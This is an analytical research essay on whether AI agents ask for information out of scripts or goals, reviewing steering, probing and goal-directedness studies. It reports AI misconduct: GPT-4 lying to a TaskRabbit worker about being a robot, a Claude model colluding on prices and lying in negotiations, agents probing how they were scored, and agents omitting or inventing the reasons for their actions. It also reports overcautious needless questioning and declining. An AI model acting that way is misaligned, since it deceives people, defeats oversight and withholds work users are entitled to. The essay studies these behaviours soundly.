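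If the agent is imitating human questions, how often it asks should depend on how closely the situation resembles the human exchanges in which such questions occur, and the base model should ask them before any training on rewards. If the agent has learned a cautious policy, how often it asks should depend on what could go wrong, so it should ask more often before sending a draft than before opening one. Zavattari and colleagues call the pattern caution, but they did not vary the possible harm or the stage of training.

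One result for Gemma supports the explanation that it asks because of a general policy rather than a judgement about the drafts. The researchers identified the activation direction that separates prompts telling the agent always to ask from prompts telling it never to ask. Mild steering along this direction turned all 76 needless questions into actions, compared with nine for the asking probe's direction. In Qwen, however, the same kind of direction changed only five of 74.

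A crude policy was also easier for Gemma to learn than a selective one. The researchers fine-tuned it on corrected replies and examples of its own acceptable behaviour, and limited how many of its 26 layers could change. With three layers, it failed to learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned them by never asking, even when the request was ambiguous. With 18, it learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones. Qwen learned to make this distinction with only 8 of its 36 layers. These experiments removed a habit instead of creating one, but for the same reason, a model might learn to always ask before it learns to ask selectively.

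### Confidence and declining to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) present evidence that a model's uncertainty affects its behaviour in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Their four-phase study examined the decision to decline a question, much like the experiments in which monkeys could decline a memory test.

In the first phase, models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to decline. A model's confidence was measured as the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. A tendency to decline could not affect this measure, because models could not yet decline.

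The second phase added a fifth option, declining to answer. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. A rise of 0.1 in its confidence from the first phase made declining about 12 percentage points less likely.

Low confidence could accompany some other feature that prompts declining, such as an obscure topic. To account for this, the researchers included three other predictors in a regression: how often GPT-4o got the question right in 20 further runs with the options reordered, how much relevant material a search system could retrieve, and ten numbers summarising the question's meaning. Confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor, but by itself it accounted for a modest part of the variation, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11. The controls address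 the main weakness of the earlier evidence from You and colleagues, whose high- and low-confidence questions also differed in topic and wording. They do not exclude every other cue, because ten numbers are a coarse summary of a question.

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its average activations on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model handled 500 other questions. The model declined 28.2% of these without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

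In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to decline if its confidence was below a threshold T, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o's confidence and the threshold had about equally large effects, at 1.09 and 1.03, while none of the other predictors exceeded 0.22. If C is the model's confidence in per cent, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when

T ≈ 1.80C − 97.6

leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty. At a confidence of 80%, this gives a threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have answered at every threshold up to 80%. GPT-4o took both its confidence and the instruction into account, but it was far too cautious.

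These results conflict less with the study of needless questions than they seem to. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, so the low-confidence questions were also the ones the model came closest to declining. Steering with this contrast could therefore change the model's general tendency to decline as well as its uncertainty. The asking and ambiguity probes separate the two, and only the asking direction had much effect.

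A further analysis attributed 67% of the steering effect to changes in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But its measure of confidence again included the probability of declining. Since Gemma always chose the most probable option, a shift in this measure nearly determines whether the model declines, whatever caused the shift. The first, second and fourth phases don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that confidence matters, although nobody changed the confidence itself in those phases.

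### Whether declining and asking share a mechanism

Declining to answer and asking for help both avoid committing to an answer that may be wrong, so a single signal could produce both. In the fourth phase, the prompt described the option to decline as seeking the advice of an all-knowing model, so declining was nominally a request for help. In the study by You and colleagues, models that could consult an expert also did so more often when they were unsure.

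However, no adviser ever replied, and the model only had to print the number 5. To ask a useful question, an agent must also identify what information is missing and who might have it, and it can't learn either from low confidence alone. An agent that acted only on low confidence would ask even someone who couldn't answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested a different kind of uncertainty from the staging-server agent's, using facts that a model might have learned in training, such as who won an award. The agent lacks information about what its user means, which general knowledge would not supply. A model could have a working signal for uncertainty about facts but none for uncertainty about a user's intentions, or it could have both signals but only one that affects its behaviour.

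An experiment could test whether the same confidence signal drives both declining and asking by letting the agent answer, decline or ask, and varying whether the user knows the answer. If one signal drives both, steering the agent towards low confidence should make it decline more often when the user doesn't know the answer and ask more often when the user does. If steering made the agent decline more often in both cases but not ask more often, the results on confidence would not carry over to requests for information.

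The prompt may matter too. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the time. The thresholds had little effect on Gemma until they tried 20 versions of the instruction and chose the one that worked best. A model may use its confidence when prompted to and otherwise follow a habit.

### Signals for unknown names and ambiguous questions

In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found directions in the activations of Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model knows a named person, place, film or song. Steering towards "unknown" made a chat model decline questions about familiar names, and steering towards "known" made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones. Such a signal could also contribute to requests for help, but the study did not examine them.

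Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes to detect ambiguous questions from the activations of three open models. A single neuron, their term for one of the thousands of numbers in a layer's activations, was enough to detect most ambiguous questions in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B needed three. The same neurons worked on two different sets of questions.

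The researchers then steered these neurons on 500 ambiguous questions per set, all of which the models had answered directly. Between 11.6% and 52.0% of the new replies asked for clarification, noted that the question was vague or declined to answer. Steering the whole layer raised the range to 53.6–93.2%.

This does not show that recognising ambiguity causes the change. Zhang and colleagues derived the steering direction by comparing ambiguous questions that the model had declined to answer or asked about with clear questions that it had answered. The two groups differ in both ambiguity and the model's behaviour, so the direction may represent both. A fairer comparison would derive the asking direction from ambiguous questions only, and the ambiguity direction from directly answered questions only.

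The clear questions were also reworded versions of the ambiguous ones, with added detail. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" became clear once it specified Russia. A neuron that responds to missing places and dates would often tell such questions apart. Its response may carry useful information about ambiguity, but a script could rely on the same cue. The neuron would not help distinguish the two prompts about Sam's draft, because their instructions are identical.

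### Needing a tool and calling it

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared whether a model needs a tool with whether it calls one. A strong model may know an answer that a weak one has to look up, so they measured need separately for each model, whereas earlier tests had given each question the same label for all models. They had each model try every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as needed if the model got the question wrong at least once. They then gave the model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems or a search tool for 817 factual questions, and recorded whether it called the tool.

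The decision did not match the need in 26.5 to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of the factual questions. Their counts also give the rates at which each model called the tool when it did and did not need it:

| Model | Arithmetic, needed | Arithmetic, not needed | Facts, needed | Facts, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
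| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model called the tool more often when it needed the tool, but the difference was usually small. In the eighth, Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator slightly less often on the problems it could not solve reliably on its own.

Some of the mismatches are defensible. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten attempts, and one mistake is enough to count it as needing the tool. If a call takes time or money, answering directly may still be the better choice, as it was when a log made one staging server 95% likely.

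Probes on the activations could often predict whether the model needed the tool and whether it was about to call it. The probes' directions for need and action were nearly perpendicular at the last token in the last layers. The same was true of Llama 3.1 70B. When Cheng and colleagues traced the mistakes, the need probe was usually right and the model's action wrong. They conclude that the models mostly recognise the need but fail to act on it, which they call a knowing-doing gap.

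This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers trained the need probe on examples labelled with the right answer, an advantage the model did not have. The probe may also combine clues that the model never combines. In arithmetic, the length of an expression indicates much of its difficulty, and the need probe did worse on factual questions, where the wording gives fewer clues. The perpendicular directions are also unsurprising, since needing and calling were only weakly related in the models' behaviour. Steering along the action direction corrected 66 to 100% of the wrong decisions, but the researchers did not steer along the need direction, so their results don't show whether the recognised need has any influence.

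Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using six models and 18 kinds of task. The tasks ranged from sums and capital cities to long programs and facts about invented places. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks that most models could solve without tools. A probe predicted whether a model would fail without the tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen task that needs the tool above one that doesn't. It stayed at 0.83 or more within each of the easy, medium and hard groups, so the probe was not just detecting difficulty level.

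The models also called tools less often when the prompt described them as expensive, making an average of 0.55 fewer calls per easy task and 0.35 fewer per hard one. An agent that weighed the value of each call would show a larger gap between easy and hard tasks. Sun and colleagues produced a larger gap by using the probe to choose how the model's reply began. This reduced calls by 0.66 per easy task and 0.24 per hard one, while lowering overall accuracy by only 1.7 points.

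### Representations of the goal

These studies all concern the model's knowledge and abilities, but a goal-directed request also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Evidence about how models represent goals comes from simpler settings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined a language model moving through a grid towards a target. Probes recovered a rough map from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

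A goal-directed agent should have a map that contains its target, but finding one with a probe does not alone show that the agent uses it. For information requests, an experimenter could swap the agent's representation of the goal while keeping the prompt the same. If the staging-server agent then acted as though either machine would do, it should stop asking which one the engineer means. If it kept asking, its question would not depend on that representation.

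### Reasons that agents leave out or get wrong

An easier approach is to read the agent's own explanation. How reliable that explanation is depends on whether agents mention what influences them. *Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated home robot that carried out 24 errands per episode, such as finding the owner's keys. In half the episodes, a clue like an arrow on the floor usually pointed to the room with the requested item. Nobody told the agent about the clue, but the prompt told it to explain each action before taking it.

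With a working clue, GPT-6.1 Sol went straight to the right room 23 percentage points more often than without one, but stated the pattern in only 7% of episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 14 points and stated the pattern in 33% of episodes, and Gemini 4 Argon gained 26 points and stated it in 67%. None of the three told the owner about the pattern.

An agent can follow an arrow without having learned that arrows are reliable, so in some cases it may have left the pattern out because it was following arrows by habit and hadn't noticed one. Two of the five kinds of clue avoid this problem because the agent could use them only by connecting several errands. The omissions also need not be concealment, since GPT-6.1 Sol recognised most patterns on a checklist afterwards, though it hardly ever mentioned them in a handoff note.

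Agents also reported patterns that did not exist. In episodes where the researchers had disabled the patterns, the four agents claimed one or cited one as a reason for an action in 27 to 67% of cases. Asking Claude Opus 5.5 to report anything unusual raised its rate from 33 to 79%. Asking for more explanation therefore increased both true and false statements.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured how often a stated reason matches the apparent cause of a choice. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the most important attribute. From 400 other problems for each topic, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

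log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ_f β_f d_f

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is A's advantage over B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. The apparent cause is the attribute whose term β_f d_f most favours the predicted choice.

The fitted weights predicted 80% of new choices, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute a model named matched the apparent cause in only 61% of cases. This rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano when choosing software without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini when choosing policies with it. Extended reasoning raised the rate for three of the four model families and lowered it for the fourth.

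Part of the mismatch comes from the method. When the fitted weights predict the wrong choice, the apparent cause favours the option the model rejected, so a reason that supports the model's actual choice cannot match it. If the models always named an attribute that favoured their actual choice, they matched in about 76% of the cases where a match was possible (0.61/0.80). That is much better than naming an attribute at random, but too unreliable to establish why a model made a choice from a single explanation. Even when their reasons did not match, the models rarely named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so a plausible reason is not necessarily the right one.

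### "I need to ask because I don't know"

Suppose the staging-server agent writes, "I need to ask because I don't know which server you mean." This makes one claim about what the agent knows and another about why it asks. A reader can check the context to see whether the address is missing. If the address is there, the agent has at least overlooked something it could have used. Even if it is missing, the stated reason could be wrong, because the agent might have asked with the address available. Four of the five models in the steering study usually asked about Sam's draft when only one draft fitted.

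A reason that an agent writes before acting could itself affect what the agent does, because later tokens depend on that text whether or not it described anything in the activations beforehand. Sun and colleagues started a model's reply with a sentence stating either that it could manage alone or that it needed a tool, then let the model continue. This strongly influenced the Qwen models, but the Llama models partly ignored it.

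A statement can influence an agent's decision and still be wrong about what the agent needs. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked models whether a tool was necessary before letting them solve the problem. On the factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" every time and never used the search tool, although it needed help with 28% of them. Its actions always matched its answers, but because the answers never varied, they could not show which questions it needed help with. Across the four models and two tasks, asking for this judgement also changed 18 to 49% of the decisions. Asking an agent why it needs information may therefore change the behaviour being studied.

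When Sun and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. The model often wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

An experimenter could test whether the agent's question depends on the missing address or on its sentence about the server by changing each separately. Adding the address to the context should make both the sentence and the question disappear. If the address is still missing but the sentence is replaced with "I already know which server you mean", an agent that responds to the missing address should notice the contradiction and still ask. If it restarts a server instead, the sentence influenced it more than the missing address did.

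Longer reasoning can be better evidence when the agent could not have reached the decision without it. In the game with three boxes, for example, Qwen3-8B rarely followed the best policy unless it could reason in writing, so the written steps evidently helped it choose. The same could be true of an agent that lists both servers, works out which command would follow from each answer, and weighs the harm of a wrong restart against the engineer's lost time. The written comparison is part of how the agent decides if changing one of those figures changes whether it asks. If it asks regardless of the figures, the comparison may be just another learned way to introduce a question.

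## What the difference implies for forecasts of agency

Whether an agent's question followed a script or served a goal matters little to a user whose server restarts correctly, but it matters more to people who want to predict what later agents will do with more tools and less supervision. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes agency roughly as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. One of its examples is a coding assistant that searches a code base to complete a request. Such searches are weak evidence of agency if a script produces them, but if they depend on the goal, the same system may pursue its goals in other ways too.

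### The argument

1. In familiar settings, an agent with a good script and an agent that gathers information for its goal make nearly the same requests.
2. Their requests differ in settings for which people left no examples.
3. There, a goal-directed gatherer will use any source that serves its goal, including sources nobody demonstrated, while a script can only repeat what it contains.
4. Future agents will work in such settings more often.
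5. Forecasts of their behaviour should therefore rest on tests in unfamiliar settings, not on how sensible their requests look in familiar ones.

The claim about familiar settings holds only for agents that already ask well. Many of the agents in earlier sections asked needless questions on ordinary tasks, so the fault could be found without testing them in unfamiliar settings. The argument is about agents that would no longer make such mistakes after further training.

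Suppose the engineer has gone home without saying which staging server to restart, doesn't answer messages, and needs the restart done before morning. In support tickets, technicians in this position mostly ask again, wait or pass the job on, so an agent that imitates them would probably do the same. A goal-directed agent could check which of the two machines received the release the engineer was testing, even if no ticket shows a technician doing this. It could also open the engineer's private messages, which might answer the question just as well.

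The phrase "any source that serves its goal" is therefore too strong. An agent can use only the sources it knows about and has the skill to use, and a goal that includes respecting the engineer's privacy rules out reading the messages. A safer premise is that a script is limited by the patterns it learned, while a goal-directed gatherer is limited by its ability and by what its goal includes.

### How much a test can add

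Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent gathers information for its goal and a 70% chance that it follows a script. All the numbers in this example are invented. In a familiar test, the engineer is available and two servers match. Goal-directed agents pass it 95% of the time and scripted ones 90% of the time. If the agent passes, the probability that it is goal-directed becomes

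0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

The observer has learned almost nothing. In an unfamiliar test, the engineer is away and only an undemonstrated source has the answer:

| Test | Pass rate if goal-directed | Pass rate if scripted | Probability of goal-directed after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Unfamiliar | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |

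A script that passes the familiar test once will usually pass similar tests too, so ten passes wouldn't be independent evidence. If they were, they would raise the probability to 42%.

The figure of 84% is also too high if the agent might follow a cached rule. Suppose the 70% divides into 40% for a script and 30% for a cached rule, and that agents following a cached rule pass the unfamiliar test 40% of the time. After a pass, the probability of goal-directed gathering is only 56%, with 38% for a cached rule and 6% for a script. A pass in an unfamiliar setting is therefore good evidence against a simple script but much weaker evidence against a rule that happens to cover the new case.

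### What each explanation predicts

| Change | Help-seeking script | Cached rule | Goal-directed gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools | Ignores a new source unless it resembles a familiar one | Uses a new source that shares the features of useful ones in training | Uses a new source if it offers a needed answer on better terms |
| Changed incentives | Makes the same requests | Adapts within the range of incentives it met in training | Adapts to the price of asking and the worth of the answer |
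| More reinforcement learning | Asks more or less overall, depending on the reward | Learns more exceptions and covers more situations | Judges the worth of answers better and finds more ways to get them |
| Longer tasks | Repeats requests at familiar points and misses new gaps | Asks well until the task drifts away from its training | Keeps seeking what the remaining steps require |

The most direct evidence comes from incentives, and it favours cached rules. In You and colleagues' study, models kept consulting an expert even when doing so guaranteed a loss, and fine-tuning helped mainly within the range of charges used in training. The evidence from reinforcement learning is less clear, because a broad cached rule could explain why training on HiL-Bench transferred between kinds of task.

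The best-known test of agents in new settings is the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which puts them in abstract, turn-based environments without instructions. An agent has to act to find out what the goal is and how the environment works, and its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people. The environments avoid language and outside knowledge, so an agent can't just look for a matching example in human text. People can solve all of the environments, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

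That changed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026, with a standard harness that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December, but only with a special test setup. Anyone who took the March scores as a lasting limit on exploration by language agents would have been wrong by the autumn.

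A script copied from human troubleshooting can hardly explain these scores. A cached rule such as "try each action once and note what changes" still could, because the environments share a format and the rule is a useful way to begin in many of them. Exploring is also the obvious thing to do in a game without instructions. In ordinary jobs, an agent has more reason to continue with its planned step, and in experiments by Engländer and colleagues, agents often ignored a complete solution in their working folder.

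Longer tasks also make a model's errors less consistent, which the table does not show. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) defines error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that varies between attempts instead of recurring. This share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, including on software tasks. Harder questions take longer, but longer attempts were more incoherent even when compared with shorter attempts at the same question. On a set of science questions, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones performed better.

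We would not expect this from either a fixed script or a steady goal. A script should produce the same mistakes whenever the same cues appear, and an agent that keeps track of what it still needs should be able to recover from an unlucky start. The study measured errors in general, not information requests, but it gives reason to doubt that longer tasks alone will make agents pursue their goals more consistently.

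### Imitating people who have goals

The argument contrasts scripts with goal-directed gathering, but a model could learn goal-directed gathering by imitating people. The people who wrote its training text had goals, and predicting what they would do next often requires some representation of those goals. Marks and colleagues defend a version of this view. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose goals then largely determine the behavior users see.

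One experiment shows how a model could go beyond its demonstrations by learning from descriptions of behavior. Researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of its responses. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. Similarly, a model that had read that careful engineers check which machine has the latest release might check this itself when no one answers, even if it had never seen a transcript of an engineer doing so.

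A request is scripted because of what it depends on, regardless of where the model learned it. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that a request is scripted because the model learned it from people, as the results of Lampinen and colleagues already suggested, and the argument doesn't rely on that inference.

Imitation may still affect which sources an agent uses. A model that plays a conscientious engineer should tend to check the sources such a person would check, and leave the private messages alone. Agency that develops through reinforcement learning need not have this limit. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without training on human games. They are unsure how much of the agency in today's assistants lies outside the simulated character. A human-like character does not guarantee good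 conduct either, since people sometimes collude and lie. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profits, it colluded with other sellers on prices and lied in negotiations.

A single agent can combine a goal with habits that get in its way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through small grids to a target. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent like this would pass a test of whether it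 can get what it needs, but would still sometimes collect things it doesn't need.

### Training for results

Another objection is that how an agent first learned to ask for help stops mattering once developers reward agents for results. Training keeps whatever works, so every well-trained agent would end up making much the same requests, whether or not it started by imitation.

Rewards can distinguish between policies only in situations that occur during training. If two policies have the same action probabilities in all of those situations, they earn the same expected reward, however differently they would behave elsewhere. Training may still favour the policy that is easier to learn, but the reward is no reason to expect that policy to be the goal-directed one. In one of the steering study's fine-tuning experiments, Gemma learned not to ask at all before it could learn to ask selectively.

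*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* applies this point to an AI system's motives. One system might seek reward itself, and another might try to do well in training to gain power later. A third might have a kludge of narrow aims that happened to earn reward in training. All three could behave identically until deployment. A capable system that sought reward would then have an incentive to find creative ways to get it as new opportunities appeared, while a system with a kludge of aims would be unlikely to carry out unprecedented strategies competently.

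A large set of cached rules is much like a kludge. If the engineer always replied during training, an agent with such rules and an agent that aims at the right restart would both have learned to ask, so their training records would not distinguish them. Their behavior would differ when the engineer was absent.

The objection is stronger when training covers a wide variety of situations, because fewer unfamiliar ones remain. Motives could also change after training. The post acknowledges that its model leaves out the effect of an AI system's own reflection, which could matter more than selection by reward.

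### Harm without a goal

Predicting whether a system will be agentic is also different from predicting whether it will do harm. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a dialogue agent with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while only playing a role. A user it deceives into sending money loses the money whether or not the agent is playing a role. A scripted information request could also do harm. For example, an agent might ask for a password because such requests are common in support transcripts, then save the reply in a file that the whole company can read.

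Tests in unfamiliar settings are the better guide to whether an agent will find new ways to pursue a goal. Tests in familiar settings are still necessary, because an agent can also cause harm by imitating a script from its training text, and that harm should appear in settings that resemble the text. Such text is common because people have written at length about fraud, blackmail and sabotage.

### Weak gathering and weak ability

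Even a goal-directed agent may fail to find an unfamiliar source because finding it is hard. In the invented example, failing the unfamiliar-source test lowered the probability of goal-directed gathering only from 30% to 15%, because 40% of goal-directed agents would also have failed. If the observer had first confirmed that the agent had the necessary skills, so that 90% of goal-directed agents would pass, a failure would lower the probability to about 4%.

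Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a measure that takes ability into account. It compares how well an agent does with how well it could do if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

R is the total reward on the task, π is the agent's actual policy, π₀ is a policy that acts at random, and π* is the best policy available to an agent with the same relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the agent used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

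In their information-gathering task, the agent gets three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and must build the highest possible tower from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 9 and 8 cm tall, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Averaging four readings of each reduces this to about 5%.

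To find out how well a model could do, the researchers separately asked it to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each time adding errors from this record to the true heights and building a tower from the two blocks that now seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is the estimate of E[R_π*].

With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the best pair 17 cm. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models both build towers averaging 16.2 cm. The first measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. The second measures less accurately and could reach only 16.2 cm, so its score is 1. The first model scores lower because it built shorter towers than its measuring ability allowed.

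Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the information-gathering task, most scored below 1, which represents full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. All the models measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when they only had to estimate a height. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

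Longer conversations don't seem to be the main reason the models perform below their abilities. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The researchers also had models divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build such towers despite random disturbances, and do the same without knowing the heights in advance. The models' ranking on this measure stayed roughly the same across all four tasks. Their scores varied more, and several models that scored about 1 when dividing the blocks scored lower on other tasks. All four tasks used the same simulated blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would want hundreds of tasks in tens of domains before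 treating goal-directedness as an established trait.

A model could also score low because it is balancing its goal against speed, rather than neglecting the goal. Developers may have trained it to give short answers and finish quickly, and if it treats every extra measurement as a delay, it will take too few even though the prompt set no limit. A high score isn't conclusive either, because a script such as "measure every block ten times" could score close to 1. The formula compares results and does not examine what the agent's measurements depend on. The score therefore helps with the objection about ability, but the tests that change the agent's goal and knowledge are still necessary.

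Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their example, the goal of a mouse moving towards cheese might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its route fits all three. They acknowledge that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory control for an agent's limits, but it still requires the researcher to specify the goal. This is a serious problem for forecasts. An agent that aims to restart the right server and one that aims to have the engineer consider the job done would ask the same question today, but they might respond very differently if the engineer could not tell which machine had restarted. An experimenter can test for that difference, but no list of such tests would cover every possible goal.

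Later work has tried to separate goals from ability in other ways. *From Questions to Decisions* tests how well agents plan when they have all the hidden facts. Arghal and colleagues reconstructed GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid from its activations and judged its moves by that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were inefficient in the real grid were efficient on the reconstructed map. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than indifference to the target.

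That percentage is probably too high, because a wrong move will sometimes match an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed map, so the probes evidently missed some of the information the model used. The model could see the whole grid, so it did not need to gather information. The researchers chose this design partly because language agents, including leading ones, did poorly when they could see only part of the grid.

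### The TaskRabbit episode

In 2023, a story about GPT-4 became one of the most widely cited examples of an AI system seeking help. In the usual version, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. It hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and lied when the worker asked whether it was a robot.

*The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, the group that ran the test and later became METR, gives a fuller account. The group had told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The prompt supplied a TaskRabbit account, a fake name and a debit card. The model could not browse the web, so a researcher carried out its commands. When another CAPTCHA appeared, the model proposed to delegate it to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced this proposal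 with a written reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and the model then asked the worker.

The model came up with the lie itself. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was and should invent an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle, but it timed out before the model submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

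The episode showed that GPT-4 could hold a conversation with a stranger to get help and could produce a false explanation that suited the question. It didn't show that the model would have thought of hiring someone, because the prompt had already specified that source of help. It also didn't show whether the model lied to complete its task or because it was playing a part, since the prompt had given it a fake name and impostors who invent excuses are common in fiction. ARC Evals could have tested this by running the same conversation with a worker who had said that helping a robot was fine.

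Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, use the episode to warn against over-attribution, crediting a system with more of a mind than the evidence supports. They state that the prompts and the transcript are not public, which is only partly correct. ARC Evals published most of the transcript but removed the exact prompts and account details.

"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to confirm such findings, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest utterance was a string of 16 signs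 that repeatedly begged for an orange. Nim had apparently learned to keep signing until food arrived, which required no grammar.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers state the simpler explanation in advance and include control conditions that could confirm it. When an agent requests information, the simpler explanation is usually that it is following a script or a cached rule. Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss the possibility that AI systems scheme or pose serious risks. They say they want better evidence because those risks should be taken seriously.

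Dismissing every request as copied troubleshooting would also be a mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the main motive of the agents in one security incident seemed to be understanding how they were being scored, rather than taking answer keys. A forecast based only on help-desk habits would not have predicted this. However, METR's evidence included the agents' written reasoning, which can misstate the cause of a decision. The agents may also have been partly imitating students, who try to find out how their teachers will mark them. A control experiment could give similar agents tasks in which nothing depends on a score. If they still tried to learn how scoring worked, habit or curiosity would explain this better than the goal of scoring well.
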